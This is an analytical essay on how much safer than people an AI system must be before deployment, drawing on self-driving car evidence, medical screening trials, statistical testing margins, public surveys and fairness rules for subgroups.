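*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths each year with and without automated vehicles. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, when automated cars will arrive and how fast they will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare a policy of allowing automated cars once they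 are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions. The 10% policy saved more lives in all of them over about 30 years or more, and in nearly all of them over 15 years. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
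|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of this difference comes directly from cars that are 10% safer. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars 10% safer than people drove 1% of all miles, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. Cars 90% safer, driving 80% of all miles, would prevent about 26,600. An early launch saves so many lives in the model because the cars become much safer and more widely used sooner. In the early scenario, they are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before any are on the road in the late scenario.

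The result depends on the assumptions that automated cars need to drive a great many miles on public roads before they become very safe, and that a strict standard would therefore delay them for a long time. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would cause few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but they considered this implausible.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since provided some evidence. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* covers a much earlier stage, when the cars had driven about 21 million such miles in Phoenix and San Francisco and had 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. On that measure, a tiny fleet had almost reached the 75% standard, so the condition that Kalra and Groves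 considered implausible was nearly met, at least for robotaxis in two cities.

This suggests that a regulator can let a company run a small fleet while it improves and still require a large safety lead before allowing mass sales. A ban on driverless cars might still have done harm, since Waymo drove those 21 million miles on public roads. The evidence also covers only part of the question RAND asked. Kalra and Groves modelled cars that anyone could buy and drive anywhere, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Reaching the same standard on rural roads could take much longer.

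Independent results also favor Waymo over human drivers, except in one city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, the fourth city in the study.

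Deaths, which RAND counted, are harder to compare because they are rare. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an automated car would have to travel 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it was safer than a human driver. Waymo's total by June 2026 was about 437 million, which would have been too few even without a fatal crash.

The harm from delay can now be estimated from real driving. When Waymo's cars were driving a little over four million miles a week, the company calculated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, taking them off the road for a year would have led to about 46 more such crashes. That figure relies on Waymo's estimate that its cars have 92% fewer of these crashes than people do. If they had only 10% fewer, the same delay would have led to about five. The direct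 harm from delay is therefore largest when an AI is already far better than people, and someone who demands a clear lead would approve that AI too. For an AI that is barely better, where the two views disagree, the argument against delay must also assume that early use makes the AI improve faster.

A small advantage over people can disappear when an AI system increases how much of an activity takes place. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. A private car always carries at least its driver. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for each mile it carries someone, so a robotaxi that is 10% safer per mile would be involved in 80% more crashes than a private car for the same journeys. By Waymo's latest figures, its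 cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, or 64% fewer after this adjustment.

Kalra and Groves did not recommend merely matching human drivers either. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a stricter standard would, and thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the report as favouring "a middle ground". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work.

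### Positive risk balance

Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) was led by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, and included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its second rule is that the state may license automated driving only if doing so promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Under the third rule, unavoidable risks are no reason to refuse a system if the overall balance is positive.

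The German rule is close to parity, because any reduction in harm is enough. But it is stricter than the inequality above in one way. The commission put the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations", so a gain in convenience or mobility cannot justify extra harm. The rule would therefore not allow the trade-off behind MASAI's margin, and a car that might cause 20% more deaths could not get a licence, however many people it helped to travel.

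The commission also accepted part of the argument from delay. Its sixth rule is that introducing automated systems "may be socially and ethically mandated" if they can prevent harm. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises the findings more strongly, describing automated driving as an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than people do. The commission added that a law forcing people to use such systems would be ethically questionable. The rules give no method for adding up deaths, serious injuries and minor collisions, so two regulators could apply them to the same car and disagree about whether the balance was positive.

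### Equal averages, different mistakes

An AI and the people it replaces can have the same average accuracy but make very different mistakes. Grove and Meehl describe a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners released on parole. A sociologist counted 21 favourable and unfavourable facts about each man and compared the result with the opinions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. A parole board's choice between the two methods should depend on whether it is more worried about releasing the wrong people or holding the wrong people, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate those errors.

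The usual reply is that the board can weight the two kinds of mistake, as the clinic's director could weight missed disease and false alarms, and then compare the total harm from using the tally with the total harm from relying on the psychiatrists. This works when the same people bear both kinds of mistake. A patient might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of a missed disease in return for a much lower risk of an unnecessary biopsy.

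The argument for parity works less well when an AI's mistakes fall on different people than human mistakes do. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 60 and 30. Total deaths fall by 10%, but cyclist deaths rise by 50%. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* raises this case and suggests that society might reject such a trade even though it saves lives. A supporter of parity can answer that keeping human drivers is also a choice, which kills ten more people a year. That answer is hard to dismiss, but the cyclists did not agree to the exchange and get little from it. An average also doesn't show correlated errors, where one system repeats the same mistake across many cases. These errors are a main reason some people want AI to be clearly better than humans.

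### Small losses that add up

Small losses can add up if each new system only has to come within a set margin of the last one approved. Suppose doctors find 90% of diseased scans and a regulator allows a margin of five points. The first AI approved could find 85%, the second 80% and the third 75%. Each step is a loss of only five points, but detection has fallen by 15. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep. If the margin is relative, the losses compound. Four successive systems, each with 20% more interval cancers than the last, would raise MASAI's rate for standard screening from 1.76 per 1,000 women to 3.65.

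Such a steep decline is unlikely to happen by chance, because an AI that falls short by exactly the margin passes only about 2.5% of the time, and three in a row would pass about once in 64,000 times. Systems with smaller losses pass much more often. In a trial with 757 cases in each group, an AI that is 2.5 points worse than a 90% comparator has about a one-in-three chance of passing. If three successive systems each lost 2.5 points, all three would pass about once in 40 times, and sensitivity would end up at 82.5%. That is a realistic possibility if many companies are submitting cheap systems and each needs only one success.

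The simplest remedy is to compare every new system with the original doctors. A regulator could store a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses and the doctors' readings, and test each AI on them. But stored scans become outdated as scanners change, and a company might tune its software to them. Collecting new readings also gets harder, because after a few years there may be no doctors who still do the job.

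The regulator could instead set a total allowance. If the doctors found 90% and the current AI finds 87%, two of the original five points are left, so the next system must be within two points of the current one. This stops the decline but makes trials much bigger. With both systems at 87%, a trial with a two-point margin needs about 5,900 diseased scans in each group.

### Parity with a poor service

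If people do a job badly, an AI that does it equally badly passes. The clinic's night doctors find 74 of 100 diseased scans, so an AI that finds 80 is an improvement. But the clinic might have been planning to hire a night specialist who would find 85. If it cancels that plan because it now has the AI, patients will be worse off than they would have been with the specialist, even though the AI beat the current doctors.

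Supporters of parity reply that software is easier to improve than people, because a company can update every copy at once. Waymo's record gives this some support. Its injury-crash rate was 27% of the human rate at about 21 million miles and 18% at about 270 million, although the later figure covers more cities, so the two are not strictly comparable. Waymo also had to win over passengers and regulators in each new city, which gave it reason to keep improving. A company with a long contract to supply a hospital may have less reason to. The German commission's eleventh rule addresses this by requiring manufacturers and operators to keep improving their systems, including those already delivered, where this is technically possible and reasonable.

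If it is wrong to lose lives by refusing an AI that is slightly better than people, as the argument from delay assumes, it is also wrong to lose them by choosing that AI over an affordable alternative that is better still. The clinic should therefore compare the AI with the specialist it could hire as well as with the doctors it has. In practice, the clinic can easily avoid this comparison by saying that it could never have found a specialist, and nobody can measure the performance of a doctor it did not hire.

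## The view that AI must be clearly better than people

People who want an AI to be clearly better than humans before it takes over think trial results are often too optimistic, while supporters of parity consider them a fair forecast. An AI may do worse in use than in testing. Average results also hide some risks, such as a single system making the same mistake everywhere at once. Trials are usually too small to measure the rarest and worst harms. When researchers ask the people who will live with these systems, most want them to be better than a person. Each of these reasons suggests a different margin.

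### Testing for a lead

A test of superiority by a margin works like a non-inferiority test with the margin moved to the other side. Let C be the comparator's true success rate, A the AI's, and M the required lead:

- Null hypothesis: A − C ≤ M. The AI's lead is no bigger than M, or it has no lead.
- Alternative hypothesis: A − C > M. The AI leads by more than M.

The AI passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for A − C lies above the required lead, M. For a harm expressed as a ratio, a required lead of 20% means that the upper end of the interval must be below 0.80. In MASAI, the upper end was 1.18, so the AI procedure passed under a rule that allowed it to be up to 20% worse, but it would have failed if any lead had been required.

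The formula for the number of cases in each group is the same as for non-inferiority, except for the last term:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [C(1 − C) + A(1 − A)] ÷ (A − C − M)²

Suppose the clinic's doctors find 85% of diseased scans in the long run, and the director requires the AI to lead by five points.

| AI's true sensitivity | True lead | Diseased scans needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 points | 736 |
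| 93% | 8 points | 2,249 |
| 92% | 7 points | 5,283 |
| 91% | 6 points | 22,004 |
| 90% | 5 points | No number is enough |

The evidence needed grows without limit as the AI's true lead shrinks toward the required one. In practice, an AI therefore needs a lead of eight or ten points to meet a rule that requires five, because few companies could afford a trial large enough to show that a smaller lead meets the rule. The same AI, with 95% sensitivity, would need only about 82 diseased scans per group to pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

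### When performance falls after testing

A study of Google's mammography AI shows how much can change between a test and ordinary use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran the software on the scans of 115,973 women from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They compared it with the first of the two people who read each scan, using a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. For the ground truth, they counted every cancer that doctors found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening three years later, so sensitivity looks low for both the software and the human reader.

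The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, a difference well within the margin. For the more dangerous cancers, the confidence interval for the AI's lead in sensitivity was 8.3 to 13.5 points, so it would have passed a test that required a five-point lead.

The researchers then connected the AI to 12 screening sites in London, run by two of the five services, in the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 scans without influencing any woman's care. The AI scores each scan and recalls the woman if the score is above a threshold, which the researchers had set separately for each service using old scans. After about two weeks, they found that the AI was recalling far more women than planned, and they raised the thresholds.

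| Share of women recalled | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two points above the first reader's. The new threshold achieved that at the first service but not the second.

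Fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, so nearly all the extra recalls were of healthy women. With the original thresholds, the AI's specificity must have been at least six points below the first reader's at both services, so it would have failed the five-point margin it had passed easily on the old scans. The AI was still about as good as before at ranking scans from least to most suspicious, but the thresholds were wrong for 2023. Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to newer scanners, a different mix of patients, and radiologists who had become less likely to recall healthy women.

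Requiring the AI to lead human readers by as much as its performance is expected to drop can't work for specificity here. The first readers already cleared about 95% of healthy women, so even an AI that never raised a false alarm would lead them by less than five points. The AI's large lead in sensitivity did not help either, because the problem appeared in a different outcome. Watching the recall rate and resetting the threshold did help.

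Monitoring protects much less well against missed cancers than against extra recalls. A jump in recalls shows up within weeks, but a cancer that the AI misses may not come to light until the woman has symptoms or returns for screening three years later. A fall in sensitivity could harm patients for most of that time before anyone could measure it. Requiring the AI to outperform people by a margin before deployment is most useful for errors that take this long to detect, and the margin should reflect how much sensitivity earlier systems lost when hospitals' scanners or patients changed.

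### When every mistake has the same source

Two ways of making decisions can have the same average error rate and very different chances of a terrible month. Suppose a health service makes n decisions a month, each with an average chance p of error, and each decision-maker handles m of them. Let ρ be the correlation between two errors by the same decision-maker in the same month, and assume for now that different decision-makers err independently. The variance of the service's monthly error rate is

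p(1 − p) ÷ n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is zero, the last factor is 1 and only ordinary chance variation remains. Even a tiny ρ matters when m is large. Suppose there are a million scans a month, the average error rate is 5%, and ρ is 0.0084. That ρ means each decision-maker's error rate typically moves about two percentage points up or down from month to month. A thousand doctors could read 1,000 scans each, or one model could read them all.

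| | 1,000 doctors | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per month | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 670 | about 20,000 |
| Chance of 80,000 errors or more in a month | practically zero | about 1 in 15 |

The doctors have bad months too, but at different times, so their bad months mostly cancel out. The model's bad month is everyone's bad month. (The last row assumes that the monthly rate follows a bell curve.)

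Someone who worries about this could set the lead by limiting bad months. If the director wants the model's worst month in 20 to be no worse than an ordinary month with doctors, the model's average error rate must be about 3%, a lead of 40%. This assumes that the model's month-to-month variation shrinks in proportion to its average error rate.

Over many years, though, a model and a group of doctors with the same average make the same number of mistakes. The swings justify requiring the model to be better on average only if 80,000 errors in one month do more harm than the same errors spread over several. That is plausible for recalls. With the original thresholds, the London services would have had to handle two or three times as many recalls at once from the AI as from first readers, and the queue at a follow-up clinic with a fixed staff would also have delayed women who did have cancer.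 It is less clear for missed cancers, because each does about the same harm to the patient however many others are missed that month.

The comparison also makes the doctors look better than they are. They share textbooks, guidelines and scanners, so their mistakes are correlated too. If a common cause shifts all thousand doctors' error rates together by half a point, the standard deviation of their monthly total rises from about 670 to about 5,000. A shared fault is also sometimes easier to repair. Kelly and colleagues changed one number per service after two weeks, whereas retraining a thousand doctors who had each drifted differently would take far longer.

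The results also illustrate how a common cause works in practice. The AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% on its newer one. Any service that replaced the older scanner with the newer one would have seen a similar jump, though the women scanned on the two machines may have differed in other ways. The paper warns that a blind spot in such software could go unnoticed and do great harm when the software is widely used.

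Keeping a person in the process reduces this risk without requiring a bigger lead. In a simulation on the old scans, Kelly and colleagues replaced the second reader with the AI and kept the first. This combination found 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had found. The AI and the human reader overlooked different cancers often enough to catch some of each other's misses. The case for requiring a lead is stronger when an AI works alone, because no one catches its misses.

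### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that a trial may not see any, which says little about whether they will happen later. If a harm occurs at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the chance of a clean record at that rate has to be no more than 5%. So rn must be at least ln 20, or about 3, and the number of clean miles needed is

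n = 3 ÷ r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this rule to self-driving cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. The rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the national average for human drivers. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 271 million, and at its recent pace it would have passed 275 million in early July. If one person has died in a crash involving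 its cars, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and if two have died, about 578 million. The method also uses the national average as the baseline, although Waymo's cars drive only in cities.

Requiring self-driving cars to have a lower death rate than human drivers greatly increases the miles they must drive to prove it. Showing that they are ten times as safe means r has to be a tenth as large, so the fleet needs 2.75 billion miles without a death. At Waymo's four million miles a week, that takes about 13 years.

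If deaths occur, as they eventually will, the required distance depends on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving they were safer. Cars with 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion. If a regulator required cars to be at least 10% safer, those with 20% fewer deaths would need about 45 billion miles, because halving the gap between the true improvement and the required one quadruples the miles needed. These figures are too low, since they assume that the human death rate is known exactly and doesn't change. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got safer.

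A regulator can partly make up for ignorance about a rare harm by requiring a lead in a common one. After 100 million miles without a death, the rule shows only that the death rate is below about 3 per 100 million miles, so the cars could still be causing 1.9 more deaths than people would. People cause 77 reported injuries over the same distance. If the regulator counts a death as equal to 20 injuries, the cars must prevent about 38 injuries, a lead of about 50%, for the regulator to be sure that they do less harm overall. After 275 million miles without a death, the upper limit on the cars' death rate falls to the human rate, and this reason for requiring a lead no longer applies.

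### What the public asks for

Several researchers have asked people how safe a self-driving car must be. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Half judged risks from self-driving cars and half judged risks from cars with human drivers. Respondents rated whether they could accept risks of different frequencies, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. For the same share of each group to accept the risk of death, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers.

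Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. But half the Korean respondents would accept a yearly risk of death from human driving of no more than 1 in 100,000. The actual risk was 8.5 in 100,000, about eight times that limit, yet people still drive. The risks people call acceptable partly reflect what they wish for, so it is safer to use the ratio between the two answers than the risk level.

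American surveys have mostly asked people to compare self-driving cars with themselves. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most drivers in an online sample rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. According to the popular-science programme Loh Down on Science, Nees surveyed 500 people, who wanted the cars to drive as safely as the best 1% of human drivers.

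*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 Americans in total. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average driver a taxi, either self-driving or human-driven, would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. If those people did all their travelling in such cars and everyone else carried on as before, crashes would fall by only about 1%. The same respondents were very confident in their own driving, with a median estimate that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

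The third study tested whether this confidence causes the high demands. Half of the 1,925 participants were told that most people overrate themselves. They lowered their own safety ranking from the 73rd percentile of drivers to the 61st and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Correcting people's overconfidence therefore does not seem to make them content with an average AI. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. Much of the demand for better-than-average safety thus applies to any hired driver, and the extra demand on self-driving cars is about 11 percentile points.

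Surveys of doctors and the public have found support for this view. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, posted questionnaires to random samples of 500 Swedish doctors and 500 other adults in 2025, and 45% of the doctors and 31% of the other adults replied. One question described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain, refers 84 of 100 true emergencies, and needlessly refers 66 of 100 patients who are not emergencies. The doctors wanted an AI to catch 95 of the emergencies, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. Both groups wanted the needless referrals cut to 50. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said an AI should make no more errors than the best dermatologist.

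These surveys measure what people say about a choice most of them have never faced, and the answers depend on how the question expresses safety in numbers. Some people would reject a driverless car however large its safety lead. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a US poll in which 32% would still choose a human driver if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, even though Waymo's reported safety record was already far better than that of human drivers.

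Public demand is still some reason to require AI to be clearly better than people. A self-driving car can't save lives if people refuse to ride in it, and pedestrians hit by one never chose to take the risk. But a survey is a poor way to choose the size of the margin, since a regulator who followed the Swedish public would reject every system that ever missed an emergency.

### Whether a lead is a double standard

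One objection to requiring AI to be clearly better than people is that it holds a machine to a standard people don't meet, and that others would suffer while the proof was gathered. Some of the attitudes behind the requirement are also hard to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine.

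A hospital department in Copenhagen had a similar reaction to its AI, which diagnosed knee arthritis from X-rays and got its first patient wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked the staff what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The 44 staff whose answers they analysed accepted an average of 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. In an earlier test, the AI had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10% to 14%. Holding only the AI to the 6.8% limit would have left the task to people who made about as many mistakes. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, go further and argue that medical AI should face lower standards than people.

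The best answer to this objection is that an AI's lead in a test may not carry over to real use. If an AI will probably lose five points when it moves from old scans to new ones, it needs a five-point lead in the test to match the doctors in use. The doctors need no such allowance if the hospital has measured them in their current work. This answer justifies a required lead only if its size matches a real uncertainty. It doesn't justify the Copenhagen staff's limit, which came from distrust, or keeping the same lead after the uncertainty has gone.

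The harm done by waiting is a harder objection to answer, because most of the evidence comes from large-scale use. Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in crashes, proposes a staged approach. Its *Safety First, Always* (2026) would require self-driving cars to have at least ten times fewer deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers, on average, before full commercial deployment, and never to be worse than human drivers in any one operating environment. In Streetsblog NYC's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group sets a long-term goal of 100 times, and points out that flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a review by someone who contributed to the proposal, explains that cars could operate earlier in supervised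 pilots, for example once they were two or four times as safe as human drivers. Companies would gather evidence and save some lives while they worked towards the full standard.

The reviewer's argument that Waymo already meets the tenfold standard holds for crashes that cause serious injury, but the rule also covers injuries in general. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes it only about 5.6 times as safe on that measure. Under the group's wording, Waymo, the robotaxi fleet with the most evidence behind it, would still have to stay in the pilot stage.

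Requiring self-driving cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers would lead to many avoidable deaths if the cars were ready for wider use. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Cars that were five times as safe as human drivers would save about 320 of them for every 1% of miles they took over. If a tenfold rule held such cars to 1% of miles when they could have been driving 10%, about 2,900 more people would die each year. Uncertainty about the cars' safety can't justify those deaths once there is solid evidence that they are five times as safe.

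A regulator could instead change the required lead as the fleet grows. The part that covers uncertainty about the death rate should shrink as clean miles accumulate, as in the calculation where the required lead in injuries fell from 50% to none. The part that covers correlated errors should grow, because a faulty update would do fifty times as much damage when the system drives 50% of miles as when it drives 1%.

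## The view that no group may end up worse off

An AI system can match people on average, or beat them by a wide margin, and still make worse decisions than they did for some of those affected. The third position rules this out. For every group named in advance, the AI must be non-inferior to the people who made decisions for that group before. With C, A and M as before, and the success rates taken group by group, the hypotheses are:

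- Null hypothesis: C − A ≥ M in at least one group.
- Alternative hypothesis: C − A < M in every group.

People often confuse this rule with two others. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 diseased patients a year, 800 from the city and 200 from nearby villages, and can choose among four AI systems. The table gives the share of diseased patients each system would find in the long run.

| | City (800) | Villages (200) | Everyone |
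|---|---|---|---|
| Current doctors | 85% | 80% | 84.0% |
| System A | 92% | 70% | 87.6% |
| System B | 78% | 78% | 78.0% |
| System C | 87% | 81% | 85.8% |
| System D | 83% | 90% | 84.4% |

System A has the best average, but it finds 20 fewer village patients than the doctors do, along with 56 more city patients. If the hospital required equal performance across groups, it would choose System B, which is worse than the doctors for everyone. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a medical example in which treating two groups at the same rate could harm both. If the hospital wanted to do the best it could for the worst-off group, it would choose System D, whose result for that group, 83%, is the highest of the four, although city patients lose two points. Only System C passes if the hospital tolerates no loss in any group, but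 System D would also pass if it allowed losses of up to five points.

Trying to protect the worst-off group can leave another group worse off than under the baseline. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages, using the average income as the baseline prediction. One established method, minimax regret, is designed to keep every group's error as close as possible to the lowest error achievable for that group. Non-white workers had about ten times as much room for improvement, so the method fitted the model mostly to them and achieved 82% of their possible improvement. Its predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. Han and colleagues propose a method that gives both groups 57% of their possible improvement, and they prove that it leaves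 no group worse off than under its baseline.

### Moving risk onto other people

The moral case for the rule is that nobody should be made less safe for another person's benefit. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, apply this to driving in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They accept that automated cars must cause less total harm than human drivers, but argue that a lower total can conceal a transfer of risk from one group to another.

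In one hypothetical example, road deaths fall by half but everyone who dies is a child getting on or off a school bus. The example was prompted by a real crash in which a Tesla hit a student leaving a bus. The researcher Noah Goodall thought that a car which killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, although it would save 900 lives overall. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

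Koopman and Widen propose a narrower rule than the Commission's. They want no net transfer of risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups, such as children, cyclists, road workers, people with impaired sight or hearing, and people with darker skin. Under their rule, a car could become slightly more dangerous for its occupants if it became much safer for pedestrians. The Commission's rule would forbid this, because car occupants are also a category of road user. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) seems closer to the Commission, advising companies to avoid increasing any group's risk. The narrower rule fits the moral argument better, since occupants choose the car and benefit from the journey.

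There is little evidence of actual risk transfer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. It also notes that the district is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. More fire engines mean more chances for a robotaxi to get in the way, so the count doesn't show that residents are worse off than they were with human drivers. Showing that would require comparing robotaxis with human drivers on the same streets.

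Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a survey in which ordinary road users were willing to accept a trade that the rule forbids, bearing a higher risk of collision themselves so that fewer people would be involved in an accident. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that an automated car distributes risk among road users all the time, explicitly or implicitly. For example, a car that keeps further from a cyclist may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic.

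The moral argument for this view is stronger when people can't move between groups. Most drivers are also pedestrians, and they might reasonably accept a little more danger on foot in exchange for much less in the car. People with dark skin or poor eyesight can't change groups, so any loss to those groups would fall on the same people every day.

### The same rule for models

Machine-learning researchers have developed a version of the rule in which the comparator is another model. In *Fairness without Harm* (2019), Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes consider medical models that use traits such as sex and ethnicity. They argue that equal performance is the wrong aim in medicine, where the relevant principles are to do the best for each patient and to do no harm. If doctors use a separate model for each group, they say, it should meet two conditions:

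- Rationality: each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as a single model that ignores group membership.
- Envy-freeness: each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model would be.

Ustun and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of about 600 people in which the same symptoms predict opposite outcomes. Separate models get 33% of cases wrong in each group. A single model fits the slightly larger group, getting 33% wrong there and 67% wrong in the other. Forcing the single model to be equally accurate for both groups makes it wrong in 50% of cases in each. This leaves the larger group worse off than the unconstrained single model did, and both groups worse off than separate models would.

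Later work found that including personal traits in a model can harm the people who supply them. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) compares models that screen for sleep apnoea with and without patients' age and sex. Adding these traits cut the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. The second increase is only one or two patients in a group of 49, which would mean little by itself, but the same pattern appeared in separate test data. With the most common type of model, at least one group had a statistically significant loss in accuracy in four of the paper's six clinical datasets.

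Repairs don't always work. In one heart dataset, a change that removed the harm to older men harmed older women. A more reliable repair is to give each harmed group the predictions of the model that ignored their traits. Researchers have since tried to do without recorded traits. The method in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns how to divide people into groups, trains a model for each, and then estimates how likely it is that the people in a test set are no worse off.

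All these methods compare one model with another, which is easy because running both on the same records costs almost nothing. Comparing a model with the people it would replace is harder, because someone has to measure how well those people served each group.

### Why good systems fail the joint test

Running ten tests usually raises the chance of a false result, so statisticians make each test stricter. The no-worse rule doesn't need this correction because the AI must pass the test for every group, so extra tests can only lower a bad AI's chance of approval. The same reasoning applies to a trial that must pass on every outcome.

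A search for disparities, by contrast, needs to correct for the number of comparisons it makes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with everyone outside it and counts any significant difference as a finding, so it divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. This limits false alarms, but the more groups a company searches, the larger a real gap has to be before the search flags it. A search that flags nothing is therefore not evidence that the AI meets the no-worse rule.

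The no-worse rule can cause good systems to fail. In the earlier example, where the AI and the human judges both succeeded 90% of the time, 757 cases per arm gave the AI a 90% chance of passing with a five-point margin. If ten groups each have 757 cases per arm, the chance of passing all ten tests is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To restore a 90% chance overall, each test needs a power of 0.9^(1/10), or 98.95%, which raises z₂ in the sample-size formula from 1.28 to 2.31. Each group then needs (1.96 + 2.31)² × 0.18 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,312, cases per arm.

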